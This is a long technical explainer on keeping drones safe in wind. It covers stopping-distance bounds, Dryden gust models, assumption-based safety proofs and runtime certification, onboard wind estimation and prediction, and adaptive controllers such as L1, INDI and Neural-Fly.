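Take a drone flying towards a wall at speed v. Its brakes are its rotors, which can slow it at a rate a. A tailwind pushes it forward with an acceleration of up to D, so in the worst case it slows at only a − D and needs a distance of

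d = v² / (2(a − D))

to stop. With v = 10 m/s and a = 6 m/s², which corresponds to a tilt of about 31 degrees at constant height, the results are as follows.

| Disturbance bound D (m/s²) | Time to stop (s) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | never stops | no safe distance |

How close the drone can safely fly to a wall depends on D, the acceleration from wind that the engineers assume. If they assume 1 m/s² and the actual figure is 4 m/s², a drone that starts to brake 10 metres from the wall hits it at 7.7 m/s. If they assume 5 m/s², the drone has to keep 50 metres from any wall ahead of it, which rules out most work in streets. If they assume 6 m/s², it cannot safely fly towards a wall at all.

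Measurements do not always narrow the choice of D. Choi and colleagues recorded sideways forces between 0.2 and 0.6 times the weight of their 27-gram quadrotor, which correspond to values of D between about 2 and 5.9 m/s². Over that range, the stopping distance of the drone in the table increases from 12 metres to more than 400.

Engineers can soften the trade-off by having the drone fly more slowly. With 25 metres of free space, it can approach at 15.8 m/s if D is 1, at 10 m/s if D is 4 and at 7.1 m/s if D is 5. They can also account for how long a gust lasts. The formula assumes the wind pushes at full strength until the drone stops, but many gusts are shorter than that. If a push of 5 m/s² lasts three seconds, the drone stops from 10 m/s in about 30 metres instead of 50. However, the calculation then also depends on the assumed length of the gust, and a real gust can last longer. A system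 can also revise its bound in flight using its own measurements, which moves part of the choice from design time to runtime.

### Gusts in the Dryden model

To simulate gusts, or to choose a bound for them, engineers often turn to the Dryden turbulence model, which the US Department of Defense accepts for some aircraft design and simulation work. The model generates random gusts around a mean wind. A computer produces white noise, a random signal in which each value is unrelated to the last, and a filter smooths it so that the gust speed at one moment resembles the speed just before. For gusts along the direction of flight, Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, gives the filter as

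H(s) = σ √(2L / (πV)) × 1 / (1 + (L / V)s)

where σ is the standard deviation of the gust speed, L is a length that represents the typical size of a gust, V is the drone's airspeed and s is the variable in which engineers write filters. It follows that gust speeds t seconds apart have a correlation of e^(−Vt/L). With an airspeed of 8 m/s and gusts 10 metres long, the correlation falls to 37 percent after 1.25 seconds.

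The strength of the gusts depends on the mean wind and the height. *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2024) gives the standard low-altitude formulas for the vertical and horizontal gusts:

σ_vertical = 0.1 V₀ and σ_horizontal = σ_vertical / (0.177 + 0.000823 z)^0.4

where V₀ is the mean wind at 20 feet and z is the height in feet. For a mean of 8 m/s and a height of 33 feet (10 metres), the horizontal standard deviation is about 1.5 m/s. If the mean at that height is also about 8 m/s, the wind exceeds 8 m/s half of the time. It exceeds 12.5 m/s for about 0.13 percent of the time, or 0.8 seconds in a ten-minute flight, and at that speed it exerts 2.4 times the force. A wind limit of 8 m/s therefore needs to specify whether it applies to the mean or to the gusts.

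The mean wind for a Dryden gust model has to come from another source. *Quad-rotor Flight Simulation in Realistic Atmospheric Conditions* (2019) compares Dryden gusts with a detailed simulation of the air near the ground. It takes the mean wind for both from that simulation because the usual software routine for the mean was far cruder.

To keep the model easy to use, gust speeds are assumed to be Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve. Large gusts are therefore very rare, but there is no maximum speed, so an engineer who wants a bound has to choose a probability cutoff. The model is also stationary, meaning that the mean and standard deviation stay constant. At Docklands, the swarm's readout reached 18.5 m/s. With a fixed mean of 8 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, fewer than one reading in a hundred billion would be that high. It is much more likely that the drones had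 moved into air with a higher mean speed, a change that a stationary simulation leaves out.

The model's gusts are also "frozen", as *Wind Estimation Using Quadcopter Motion* (2019) describes them, meaning that the pattern stays fixed in the air while the drone flies through it. Huang points out that the model has no coherent structures, such as a vortex peeling off a building or a sharp front between slow and fast air. Those structures cause the rare, large changes across a wide area that a Gaussian model underestimates, and they also produce exceptions of rate.

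The Dryden model does quite well for ordinary weather over open land. *Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations* (2019) describes measurements taken by a small drone on a "moderately gusty" day. Their spectrum matched the model closely, apart from slightly stronger slow variations. But a spectrum shows only how much energy the gusts carry at each frequency, so a record with a few violent gusts can have the same spectrum as one with constant mild turbulence. The match is therefore good evidence about typical gusts but weak evidence about extreme ones.

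Any safety figure from a simulation depends on the wind conditions simulated. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018) applies its method to aircraft in Dryden turbulence of "light" severity at 4,000 feet, so the resulting probability is for light turbulence. In *Towards Robust Optimization-Based Autonomous Dynamic Soaring with a Fixed-Wing UAV* (2025), Harms, Lim and colleagues fitted their turbulence model to wind data from their own glider's flight behind a Swiss mountain ridge, where gusts reached 14 m/s, and then increased the standard deviations to allow for worst-case turbulence. Their simulated glider completed 97.3 percent of 300 runs without falling below its minimum airspeed. Measured wind is a better basis than a default setting, but the worst case is still extrapolated from one flight at one site.

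### A proof and the wind it takes for granted

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its conditions, including those that nobody would think to simulate. Logicians write such a result as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

meaning that the claim C follows from the description of the system S together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. If one of the assumptions is false on a given day, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to that day's flight.

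*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that keeps track of these assumptions. It splits a system into components and gives each one a contract that states what the component guarantees and under which conditions. The tool combines proofs, simulations and plain assumptions into an argument that the whole system is safe, with a probability attached.

One of their two examples is a simulated quadrotor that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and must move closer whenever it is far from either. It finds its position by satellite and by visual-inertial odometry, which combines motion sensors with a camera that tracks features on the ground. Wind affects the odometry because the quadrotor loses sight of those features when it leans hard.

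| Component | Guarantee | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Error of at most 0.3 m | Good reception | Assumed |
| Visual-inertial odometry | Error of at most 0.3 m | Horizontal wind up to 6 m/s | Assumed |
| Response to commands | Movement stays close to the command | Crosswind up to 5 m/s, vertical wind up to 2 m/s | Assumed |
| Sensor fusion and steering | Correct output for the given input | None | Proved |
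| Whole drone | Meets both requirements | At least one condition above fails | Tested in 1,738 simulations |

All the entries that depend on wind are either assumptions or simulation results. The proofs cover the arithmetic done between the sensor readings and the air's physical response. The wind conditions limit only the wind's speed, not how quickly it may change.

The final figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Of the 3,718 scenes that the tool drew at random, 1,980 (53 percent) met all the conditions, and the tool counted these as successes without simulating them because the contracts imply success. It simulated the other 1,738, and none failed. At the 99.9 percent confidence that Vin and colleagues chose, the rule of three uses 6.9 instead of 3, which gives a failure rate of at most 6.9/3,718, or 0.19 percent. They report this as at least 99.81 percent correct.

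For comparison, they also simulated the whole drone in all conditions for the same eight hours, without the contracts. That produced 1,752 clean runs and a bound of 99.61 percent. The assumptions raised the bound by 0.2 percentage points, and about 17 hours of simulation without contracts would have achieved the same if every run had stayed clean. Errors in the assumptions could also outweigh this gain. If the assumed guarantees did not hold in 1 percent of the scenes within the conditions, and a collision followed each time, the drone would fail in 0.53 percent of all scenes, nearly three times the certified maximum.

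Vin and colleagues label every assumption in the output, suggest wind-tunnel tests to support the assumption about commands, and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, and a proof checker confirmed them. Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for their other example, an emergency braking system, by hand, which took much longer. As proofs become quicker to write, finding out whether their assumptions are true becomes a larger share of the work.

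Work on a safety argument doesn't end at deployment. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, concludes that a safety argument is useful only in its intended context, and that an autonomous system's surroundings may change abruptly. It recommends arguments that adapt as the context changes.

### Where wind limits are enough

For wind, a much simpler reply is that an operator can set a limit some way below what the drone can withstand, measure the wind before take-off and keep the drone on the ground when the wind exceeds that limit. Anyone can measure wind, and near the ground its speed stays within a range that meteorologists know well.

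By the Dryden formulas, the standard deviation of the horizontal wind speed at a height of 10 metres is about 19 percent of the mean wind, so the mean plus three standard deviations is about 1.57 times the mean. If a drone can hold its position in wind of up to 12 m/s, a limit of 7.7 m/s on the mean wind leaves enough margin for all but the rarest gusts.

Huang provides evidence that a margin of this kind matters more than a detailed model of the wind. In his simulations, neural-network controllers learned to hover in one of five wind conditions: no wind, single smooth gusts, statistical turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and a detailed fluid simulation of the air near the ground. He then tested the controllers in all five conditions, at mean wind speeds of up to 12 m/s. The training condition made little difference, and the controllers trained on single smooth gusts,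 which took the least computation to simulate apart from no wind, performed best in every test. The available thrust limited the drones.

The main tests used a racing drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 4.17, which has far more reserve power than most working drones. The ranking was the same for a 27-gram drone with a ratio of 2.25. Both hovered a metre above open ground, with no walls to hit or buildings to disturb the air. For that task, adding thrust would help more than refining the wind model.

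A wind limit works for a short flight over open ground if the wind is measured at flight height, the drone is in good repair and there is enough room to drift. An inspection flight close to a building lacks that room, and on a long delivery route, a reading at the launch site is a poor guide to the wind at the destination or on the way back. Operators can lower the limit, but each reduction grounds the fleet on more days, just as a larger disturbance bound closes more streets. Wind limits also don't prevent collisions with obstacles such as cranes and cables.

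### Certifying for the unexpected

An approving authority has to decide before it has all the evidence. In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) examines this problem for aircraft software that adapts itself in flight. He explains that accidents in which pilots lose control are rare and unanticipated, as are the events that lead to them. Software meant to prevent such accidents must work on the rare occasion when a crew needs it and do no harm on all other flights.

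Aviation authorities usually rely on standards that prescribe how developers must write and test software. Rushby argues that this works well in fields that change slowly, because a standard can include the lessons of past accidents, but less well for new kinds of system. He also objects that DO-178B, the main standard for airborne software at the time, addressed correctness rather than safety. Developers had to show that the code matched its requirements, so code that mishandled a condition could still pass if nobody had written a requirement for that condition.

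Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005, near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge. Both had faults, and control went to the one that could no longer send commands to the rest of the aircraft. Further backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. The crew found some tanks critically low on fuel and landed in Amsterdam. Rushby concludes that checking individual requirements during flight is unlikely to help much, because each can hold while the aircraft as a whole is in trouble.

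Rushby proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a safety case, which is an explicit argument from evidence to a claim such as "this aircraft stays under control". Developers would write the case and list its assumptions, and monitors would check them in flight and trigger a recovery if one failed. He calls the broader idea of moving part of the approval work to runtime "just-in-time certification".

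Rushby's talk *Runtime Certification* lists four reasons to accept an assumption: a separate argument supports it, all system tests succeeded, no failed test implicated it, or a check during operation confirms it. The first three rely on evidence gathered before the flight, so they have the same gaps as design-time analysis. Only a check during operation can reveal that an assumption that held in every test is false during the current flight.

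For the wall-following quadrotor, the proposal would work well for some assumptions and poorly for others. A drone can estimate the wind and compare it with limits of 6, 5 and 2 m/s. It cannot easily check that its position estimate is within 0.3 metres of its true position, since that would take a better position sensor than it has. Rushby acknowledges that not all assumptions are easy to sense. Monitors also can't check an assumption unless someone has written it down, so he planned a second type of monitor that would warn when an aircraft left the range of situations seen in testing.

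In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, its proposal for what will become Part 108 of its regulations. The proposal would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight at up to 400 feet, with drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) including their load (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Pilots on these flights cannot see how a gust affects the drone, so any wind limit has to rely on forecasts, instruments along the route or the drone's own estimate.

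The FAA describes the proposed rules as performance-based, which means they set a result and leave applicants some freedom in how they achieve it. This approach suits a field in which designs change quickly, but it requires an assessor to judge the assumptions behind each applicant's evidence, as Rushby wanted.

The FAA had not issued the final rule by early December 2026. AVweb reports that the law gives the agency until 7 December, 16 months after the proposal, and that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has had the text since 10 July. The FAA reopened public comments in January 2026 on a different set of assumptions. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. A drone that relied on this rule would be safe only if the pilots of those aircraft noticed it in time.

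## Measuring and predicting the wind during flight

A drone flying beyond its pilot's sight can estimate the wind from its own motion, using only the motion sensors it already carries for navigation. A dedicated wind sensor would be more direct, but the rotors disturb the air around it. Folk cites an experiment in which this disturbance reached about two and a half rotor diameters. A sensor has to be mounted further out than that to avoid it, and small drones have little payload to spare for one.

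### Subtracting the forces the model explains

Rearranging the equation of motion, m a = m g + T + F, gives the wind force per unit of mass:

F / m = (a − g) − T / m

An accelerometer measures a − g directly, because it does not register gravity. The flight software calculates the thrust T from the rotor speeds and the tilt, subtracts the acceleration due to thrust from the measurement, and treats the residual as the disturbance.

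Suppose a drone hovers in place while leaning north far enough that it would accelerate at 0.6 m/s² in still air. Something must be pushing it south equally hard. For the 2.59 kg quadrotor that Al Tasim and Sun simulate, air moving past at 8.2 m/s would produce that push. The drone is not moving over the ground, so 8.2 m/s is also the wind speed.

If the thrust model is wrong by 0.1 m/s², the estimate for a true wind of 8.2 m/s becomes 8.8 m/s, which is tolerable. In still air, the same error produces an estimate of 3.3 m/s, because under the square law a small force corresponds to a fairly large speed. Such estimates are therefore least reliable in light wind, although errors there usually do the least harm.

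The residual also includes the effects of everything else the model leaves out, such as a heavier parcel or a worn propeller. This is not a problem when a controller only has to cancel the total force, but a pilot who wants to know whether the wind has passed 8 m/s has to separate the wind's effect from the others.

### A disturbance observer, step by step

The raw residual is noisy, and for some motions it is not available. A gyroscope, for instance, measures how fast an aircraft rotates but not how quickly that rotation changes. Calculating the change from successive readings would magnify their noise. A disturbance observer uses a short calculation to estimate the disturbance without this step.

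Take motion along one axis, with velocity v, modelled acceleration u (from thrust and gravity) and unknown disturbance d:

dv/dt = u + d

The observer stores one internal number, z, and has one setting, the gain L. In every control cycle the software does the following:

1. It reads the velocity v and calculates the estimate d̂ = z + L v.
2. It calculates u from the thrust command.
3. It changes z at the rate dz/dt = −L (d̂ + u), ready for the next cycle.

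To see why this works, differentiate the estimate:

dd̂/dt = dz/dt + L dv/dt = −L (d̂ + u) + L (u + d) = L (d − d̂)

The modelled acceleration cancels out, and the estimate moves towards the true disturbance at a rate equal to L times the gap between them. If a disturbance of 2 m/s² starts suddenly and L is 10 per second, the estimate reaches 1.26 m/s² after 0.1 seconds and 1.9 m/s² after 0.3 seconds.

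Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, use this observer on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and prove a bound on its error. The initial error dies away exponentially, and what remains satisfies

|d − d̂| ≤ (greatest rate of change of d) / L

When the observer covers several axes, L is a matrix and its smallest eigenvalue replaces the single gain. The proof uses the error equation de/dt = dd/dt − L e, where e = d − d̂. When the error exceeds the bound, the L e term is larger than the dd/dt term, so the error shrinks.

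If the disturbance changes by 5 m/s² each second and the gain L is 10 per second, the bound on the estimation error is 5/10 = 0.5 m/s². The error reaches this bound if the disturbance keeps rising at that rate, because the estimate then lags the true value by 1/L, or a tenth of a second.

The bound on the error depends on how quickly the disturbance changes, not on how strong it is. A steady push of 5.9 m/s², the strongest that Choi and colleagues recorded, leaves no lasting error, but a push that swings back and forth twice a second can leave an error of up to 0.78 m/s² even if it never exceeds 1 m/s².

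Obstacles produce swings of this sort. Behind a 16-inch (41 cm) block in a wind of about 4 m/s, Folk measured a wake that pulsed about once a second. An observer with a gain of 10 would miss 55 percent of that swing. Wakes pulse more slowly behind larger obstacles, so a 25-metre building in a 5 m/s wind would shed a vortex roughly every 50 seconds, and the same observer would miss about 1 percent of the swing. That figure is for a drone hovering in the wake, and a drone that flies across the wake's edge at speed meets the change much faster.

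### Why not simply raise the gain?

The estimate contains the term L v, so it multiplies any abrupt error in the measured velocity by L. The bound of Raguse and colleagues does not account for sensor noise. In the table below, the disturbance again changes by 5 m/s² each second, and the velocity reading is wrong by 0.05 m/s.

| Gain (per second) | Error from delay (m/s²) | Error from noise (m/s²) | Sum (m/s²) |
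|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

For a rate of change r and a velocity error n, this rough estimate gives a best gain of √(r/n) and a total error of 2√(r n). Halving the error therefore requires a sensor with a quarter of the noise. The satellite receiver in Al Tasim and Sun's simulation has velocity noise of 0.15 m/s, which gives a best gain of about 6 and an error of about 1.7 m/s².

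The bound also requires someone to state in advance how fast the disturbance can change, which poses the same difficulty as choosing a bound on its size. A gust front sharper than assumed invalidates the result. In the study by Raguse and colleagues, the disturbance came from errors in the aerodynamic model, not from wind. It affected roll, pitch and yaw, and part of it depended on the position of the control surfaces, so rapid commands from the controller could make it change faster. When Raguse and colleagues use the estimate to limit commands, they add a separate margin until the initial error has died away.

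### From a force to a wind speed

A drone needs a model of its own drag to calculate wind speed from a force. Folk's estimator is a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the drone's state from a model and correcting the prediction with measurements. For a quadrotor, the state consists of 16 quantities: three components each for orientation, rotation rate, ground velocity and wind, plus the four rotor speeds. At each step, the filter runs 33 slightly different versions of this state through the model's equations to estimate the prediction's uncertainty.

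The filter's model assumes the wind is constant between corrections, and an engineer sets how far the estimate may drift from one step to the next. Allowing more drift, like raising an observer's gain, makes the estimate respond sooner but also makes it noisier.

Folk tested the filter on 50 simulated drones of varying mass and drag, in Dryden gusts around mean winds of up to 3 m/s along each axis. The error was about 0.5 m/s or less in half of the trials. It was larger for drones with little drag and when calibration flights had produced poor drag values. In Folk's analysis, the uncertainty is proportional to mass divided by drag, so wind estimates are less certain for heavy, streamlined drones because wind affects their motion less.

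Al Tasim and Sun replace the explicit drag model with a neural network trained on simulated flights in 1,000 wind cases, each with its own mean wind and turbulence. The network takes the last six seconds of motion and control data, plus running averages over 10 and 30 seconds, and outputs the north and east components of the mean wind. On wind cases not used in training, its direction error averaged 3.2 degrees. The error in the wind vector was 1.05 m/s for a single six-second window and 0.40 m/s after averaging over a whole flight.

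The 1.05 m/s figure better reflects the estimates available to the flight controller than the 0.40 m/s figure, which Al Tasim and Sun treat as the relevant one. The controller receives a new estimate at every step, smoothed over about three seconds, while a whole-flight average exists only after landing. The direction error fell from 5.3 degrees in winds below 4 m/s to 2.1 degrees above 16 m/s, which fits the square law.

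The network also learned to leave gusts out of its estimates, because its training targets contained only the mean wind. This suits a drone flying high over open country. Between buildings, the mean wind can change within half a second of flight, so an estimate based on 30 seconds of past data will reflect the wind in the street the drone has just left.

An airspeed sensor makes wind estimates less dependent on thrust and drag models. *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (Joshi and Kumar, 2026) combines satellite positioning, which measures motion over the ground, with a tube that measures speed through the air. Comparing the two as the drone changes heading gives both components of the wind. In simulation, this method estimated a constant wind of 2.3 m/s to within 0.15 m/s per axis. The paper does not test gusts.

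### Predicting the wind from the shape of the surroundings

All these estimators measure the wind at the drone's current position. To plan a route around strong wind, the drone also needs to know the wind in places it has not reached. Obstacles block and divert the wind in ways that depend on their shape, so a map and a wind report can be enough to predict it.

*WESPR* (Habib, Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) predicts the wind around obstacles and plans a path through it before take-off. The team tested the system indoors, in a 3 by 1.8 metre arena with polystyrene blocks for buildings and household fans for wind. The fans' positions and measured speeds stood in for reports from a local weather station. An overhead depth camera maps the blocks in about one second. A fluid simulation then calculates the steady wind around them in four seconds, and a planner takes five more to plan a smooth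 path that avoids strong winds, headwinds and crosswinds. The whole process takes ten seconds on a fast graphics card and up to 15 on a cheaper one.

Habib and colleagues flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor along these paths and along the shortest paths, five times each with the fans on. They report that maximum deviation fell by an average of 35.6 percent. The table gives the results for each course. Deviation is the largest shift between flights with the fans on and off, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The last column refers to the shortest path.

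| Course | Cut in largest shift | Extra distance | Change in mean jerk | Shortest path hit obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind | 58.7% | 15% | −23% | No |
| Crosswinds | 44.3% | 5% | −25% | Yes |
| Tailwind | 12.5% | 10% | +26% | Yes |

A plain average of the three cuts would be 38.5 percent. The figures for the last two courses are less reliable because the two planners faced different surroundings. The drone on the shortest path kept hitting obstacles there, so Habib and colleagues removed obstacles or switched off fans to obtain complete flights. The collisions are better evidence. The drone reached the goal on every course when it followed the wind-aware path, but on only one when it followed the shortest path. However, Habib and colleagues had designed the courses so that the direct route was windier. The results show that the method helps where a calmer detour exists, but not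 how often real streets have one.

The simulated wind was off by about 0.5 m/s on average at 17 measured points. A standard commercial package was off by 0.3 m/s but needed manual preparation and about two minutes of computing. To keep their simulation fast and stable, Habib and colleagues set the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity, to 250. The real value for a 3 m/s wind around a 40-centimetre block is about 80,000. Folk notes that wakes behind sharp-edged buildings keep roughly the same shape once the flow is fully turbulent, which for tall buildings can require a Reynolds number of around 10,000. The simulation's value is far below that, so its accuracy around the test block may not carry over to a building. The simulation also covers only one horizontal layer of air, and Habib and colleagues tuned the planner by hand for each course.

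### Inferring urban wind in flight

Folk's second system predicts the wind during the flight and needs no map. A lidar scans the surroundings out to 100 metres. A neural network combines the scan with the wind at the drone and a reading from upstream, and predicts the average wind at one-metre resolution in a 25-metre square around the drone. Each prediction takes about five milliseconds on a laptop processor.

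Folk trained the network on simulated wind around 64 random layouts of up to ten buildings and tested it on much larger maps, many with more than 200 buildings. The average error was 0.77 m/s in speed and 15 degrees in direction. The speed error was 23 percent lower than that from assuming the wind nearby is the same as at the drone. A network without the reading at the drone had more than twice the error, so predicting the wind ahead depends on a good estimate of the wind at the drone. In these tests the network received the true wind at the drone, and a real estimator would add its own error.

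The errors were largest in building wakes and along the boundaries between fast and slow air, where a drone meets an exception of rate. The network tended to smooth out sharp changes at the drone's position. It also predicts a 50-second average, which leaves out individual gusts.

Folk examined how much a perfect prediction of the average wind would help by giving a route planner the true average wind over the whole map in 1,024 simulated city scenarios.

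| Planner | Failed flights | Of which collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| Basic, with wind | 28.8% | 18.9% |
| Energy-saving | 18.7% | 2.5% |
| Energy-saving, with wind | 15.8% | 2.6% |

The percentages are shares of all flights. In the remaining failures, the drone stopped making progress. Knowing the wind helped both planners reach the goal more often, but a penalty on energy use, which made the drone fly more slowly, prevented far more collisions than the wind data did. The penalty also lengthened the flight from about 28 seconds to about 38. An operator who wants fewer collisions may do better to lower the speed before adding wind prediction.

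Folk also tested the complete system in a wind tunnel at NASA's Ames Research Center, with a 57-gram drone flying among plywood blocks in front of 1,134 small fans. The system ran fast enough for stable control on a type of computer that larger drones can carry. The computer weighs about 650 grams and a real lidar around 400, too heavy for this drone, so the computer stayed on the ground and software simulated the lidar.

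### Warning time and ways of going wrong

Folk's 25-metre square extends 12.5 metres ahead of the drone. In the earlier wall example, where the drone brakes from 10 m/s, that is enough room to stop if a tailwind accelerates it by 1 m/s², but only half the stopping distance if the tailwind accelerates it by 4 m/s². Folk also trained a network to cover a 45-metre square, which extends 22.5 metres ahead. That network's average error was about 1 m/s.

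| Method | Warning at 10 m/s | Main weakness | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance observer, gain 10 | None, 0.1 s late | Fast changes, sensor noise | Simulation |
| Learned estimator of Al Tasim and Sun | None, seconds late | Gusts, sudden changes in mean wind | Simulation |
| Urban wind network of Folk | 1.25 s | Wakes, sharp boundaries, gusts | Simulation, wind tunnel |
| WESPR | Whole route, before take-off | Wind or obstacles that change after planning | Indoor arena |

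A reactive estimate is always late, but new measurements correct it. If conditions change too fast, the delay can do harm. When Habib and colleagues tried adding a learned estimator to their drone, the wind in the small arena changed faster than the estimator could follow, and its delayed output made the flight jerkier.

A wrong prediction can go unnoticed for much longer, because the drone can't check it until it arrives. On the tailwind course, the planned path relied on a fan to carry the drone past an obstacle. When Habib and colleagues switched that fan off, the drone collided immediately. A path that uses the wind fails if the wind drops, so it is riskier than one that avoids the wind. Updating the plan in flight would help, but a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 100 metres during a ten-second calculation. Habib and colleagues suggest simulating smaller regions one after another.

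None of these tests took place outdoors. Researchers have, however, inferred steady wind from a drone's motion outdoors. Al Tasim and Sun cite a field campaign that measured wind profiles with a hovering multirotor, and the Docklands swarm's wind readout relied on the same principle. Researchers have so far tested the predictions of wind around obstacles only with plywood, polystyrene and simulated buildings.

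## Controllers that adapt while flying

Once a drone has estimated the wind force, an adaptive controller can cancel it by commanding an equal force in the opposite direction. If the estimate is late, part of the force remains, so some controllers are also designed to predict how the force will change as the drone moves.

### Cancelling the wind force

Suppose the controller wants the drone to accelerate at a_want. By the equation of motion, m a = m g + T + F, it should command the thrust

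T = m (a_want − g) − F̂

where F̂ is its estimate of the wind force. The actual acceleration is then

a = a_want + (F − F̂) / m

so the wind disturbs the flight only as far as the estimate is wrong, provided the rotors can supply the thrust.

A controller without the F̂ term can still resist wind, but only after the drone has moved. Position feedback works like a spring, pushing back harder the further the drone is from its target. If it supplies 4 m/s² for each metre of error, a steady wind push of 2 m/s² holds the drone half a metre off target. Conventional controllers remove this offset with an integral term, a correction that builds up slowly from past errors. Raising its gain speeds up the correction but can make the drone overshoot or oscillate.

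### What a late estimate costs

Suppose a gust suddenly pushes the drone with 3 m/s², and the estimate catches up with a time constant of 0.3 seconds, which means that the gap shrinks by 63 percent every 0.3 seconds. After t seconds, the part of the push that the controller has not yet cancelled is 3 e^(−t/0.3). The speed this adds in total is

∫ 3 e^(−t/0.3) dt = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 m/s.

Cancelling the force stops the acceleration but does not remove the speed the drone has already gained. Without feedback, the drone would be 0.64 metres downwind after one second and would keep drifting at 0.9 m/s. Position and velocity feedback has to bring it back, which takes more thrust than cancelling the gust alone.

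The unwanted speed equals the acceleration from the gust multiplied by the time constant. A disturbance observer with a gain of 10 per second has a time constant of 0.1 seconds, which reduces the unwanted speed to 0.3 m/s. Fixed delays add to that speed in the same way. On the drone that O'Connell and colleagues flew, running the code and sending the command took between 15 and 30 milliseconds, enough for the same gust to add 0.05 to 0.09 m/s, and tilting the frame then takes more time.

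### L1 adaptive control and dynamic inversion

Two widely used designs estimate the whole wind force directly, without modelling where it comes from.

L1 adaptive control runs a simple model of the drone alongside the real one. In every cycle, the software compares the model's predicted velocity with the measured velocity and estimates the force that would explain the difference. It passes this estimate through a low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations, and subtracts the result from the command. The software can update its estimate as fast as the computer allows, while the filter keeps most of the sensor noise from reaching the motors.

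Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) starts from the last command and corrects it by the acceleration that is still missing:

T_new = T_old + m (a_want − a_measured)

This formula cancels the wind even though the wind does not appear in it. The measured acceleration satisfies m a_measured = m g + T_old + F, and substituting this gives T_new = m (a_want − g) − F, the same command as before but with the true force in place of the estimate. This works only if T_old and a_measured refer to the same moment, so one INDI system that O'Connell and colleagues describe measures motor speeds with optical sensors and updates its commands 500 times a second.

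Both designs can react faster than an integral term because their speed does not depend on the position feedback gains. They face the same trade-off between delay and noise as a disturbance observer. When O'Connell and colleagues tuned the two designs for their own drone, both had filters that cut off at 5 hertz, a time constant of about 0.03 seconds.

### Predicting the force with Neural-Fly

The wind force on a drone depends on the drone's own motion as well as on the wind. On a figure-of-eight, the drone flies into the wind and then away from it, so the force rises and falls on every lap even when the wind is steady. L1 and INDI have to estimate each change from scratch, and their estimates lag slightly behind the actual force.

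A simple case shows how to avoid this. Let a drone fly straight downwind at speed v in a wind of speed w. As long as w is larger than v, the square law for drag gives a push of

c (w − v)² = c w² × 1 − 2 c w × v + c × v²

where c is a constant. The functions 1, v and v² are the same in every wind, and the weights c w², −2 c w and c do not depend on how the drone moves. A controller that has found the weights for today's wind can calculate the new force as soon as v changes, without waiting to measure it.

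Neural-Fly, the design that much later work builds on or compares itself with, applies this idea with functions learned from flight data. It writes the wind force as

f ≈ φ(x) a(w)

where x is the state of the drone, w is the wind, φ is a set of basis functions supplied by a neural network and a is a list of weights. The network takes 11 inputs: three for velocity, four for orientation and four for the commands to the rotors. It outputs four basis functions, which the controller uses for all three directions of force, so there are 12 weights in all.

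O'Connell and colleagues collected the training data by flying random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s. These 12 minutes of flight gave 36,000 data points, and training took five minutes on a desktop computer. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The software picks one of the six winds and draws two separate batches of data from it.
2. On the first batch, it calculates the weights that best fit the measured forces with the current basis functions.
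3. On the second batch, it keeps that rule for the weights and adjusts the network to reduce the remaining error.
4. In about half of the rounds, it also trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess from the basis functions which wind the data came from.

In step 3, the software also rewards the first network for making the discriminator guess wrongly. Without this reward, the network could recognise each training wind from the drone's tilt, since a drone leans further in stronger wind, and memorise the matching force. The weights would then hold little information about the wind, and the predicted force would be wrong when the drone leaned hard for another reason, such as a sharp turn in light wind. O'Connell and colleagues found that training with the discriminator reduced the error on flight paths not used in training.

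### The adaptation law

In flight, the network stays fixed and only the weights change. The controller commands the force that its model of the drone in still air calls for, minus K s, minus the predicted wind force φ â. Here â is the current estimate of the weights, K is a gain, and s is the tracking error, which combines the error in velocity with a multiple of the error in position. The weights follow

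dâ/dt = −λ â − P φᵀ R⁻¹ (φ â − y) + P φᵀ s

dP/dt = −2λ P + Q − P φᵀ R⁻¹ φ P

where y is the measured residual force.

The first term pulls the weights towards zero. With the value of λ that O'Connell and colleagues used, 0.01, this term alone would take over a minute to halve them. The middle term corrects the weights when the predicted force φ â differs from the measured force. The last term corrects them when the drone strays from its path. If the wind has pushed the drone to the right, for example, this term increases the estimate of the force to the right. The matrix P sets how strongly the weights respond. It grows with Q, which describes how fast the engineer expects conditions to change, and shrinks where measurements have already determined a weight.

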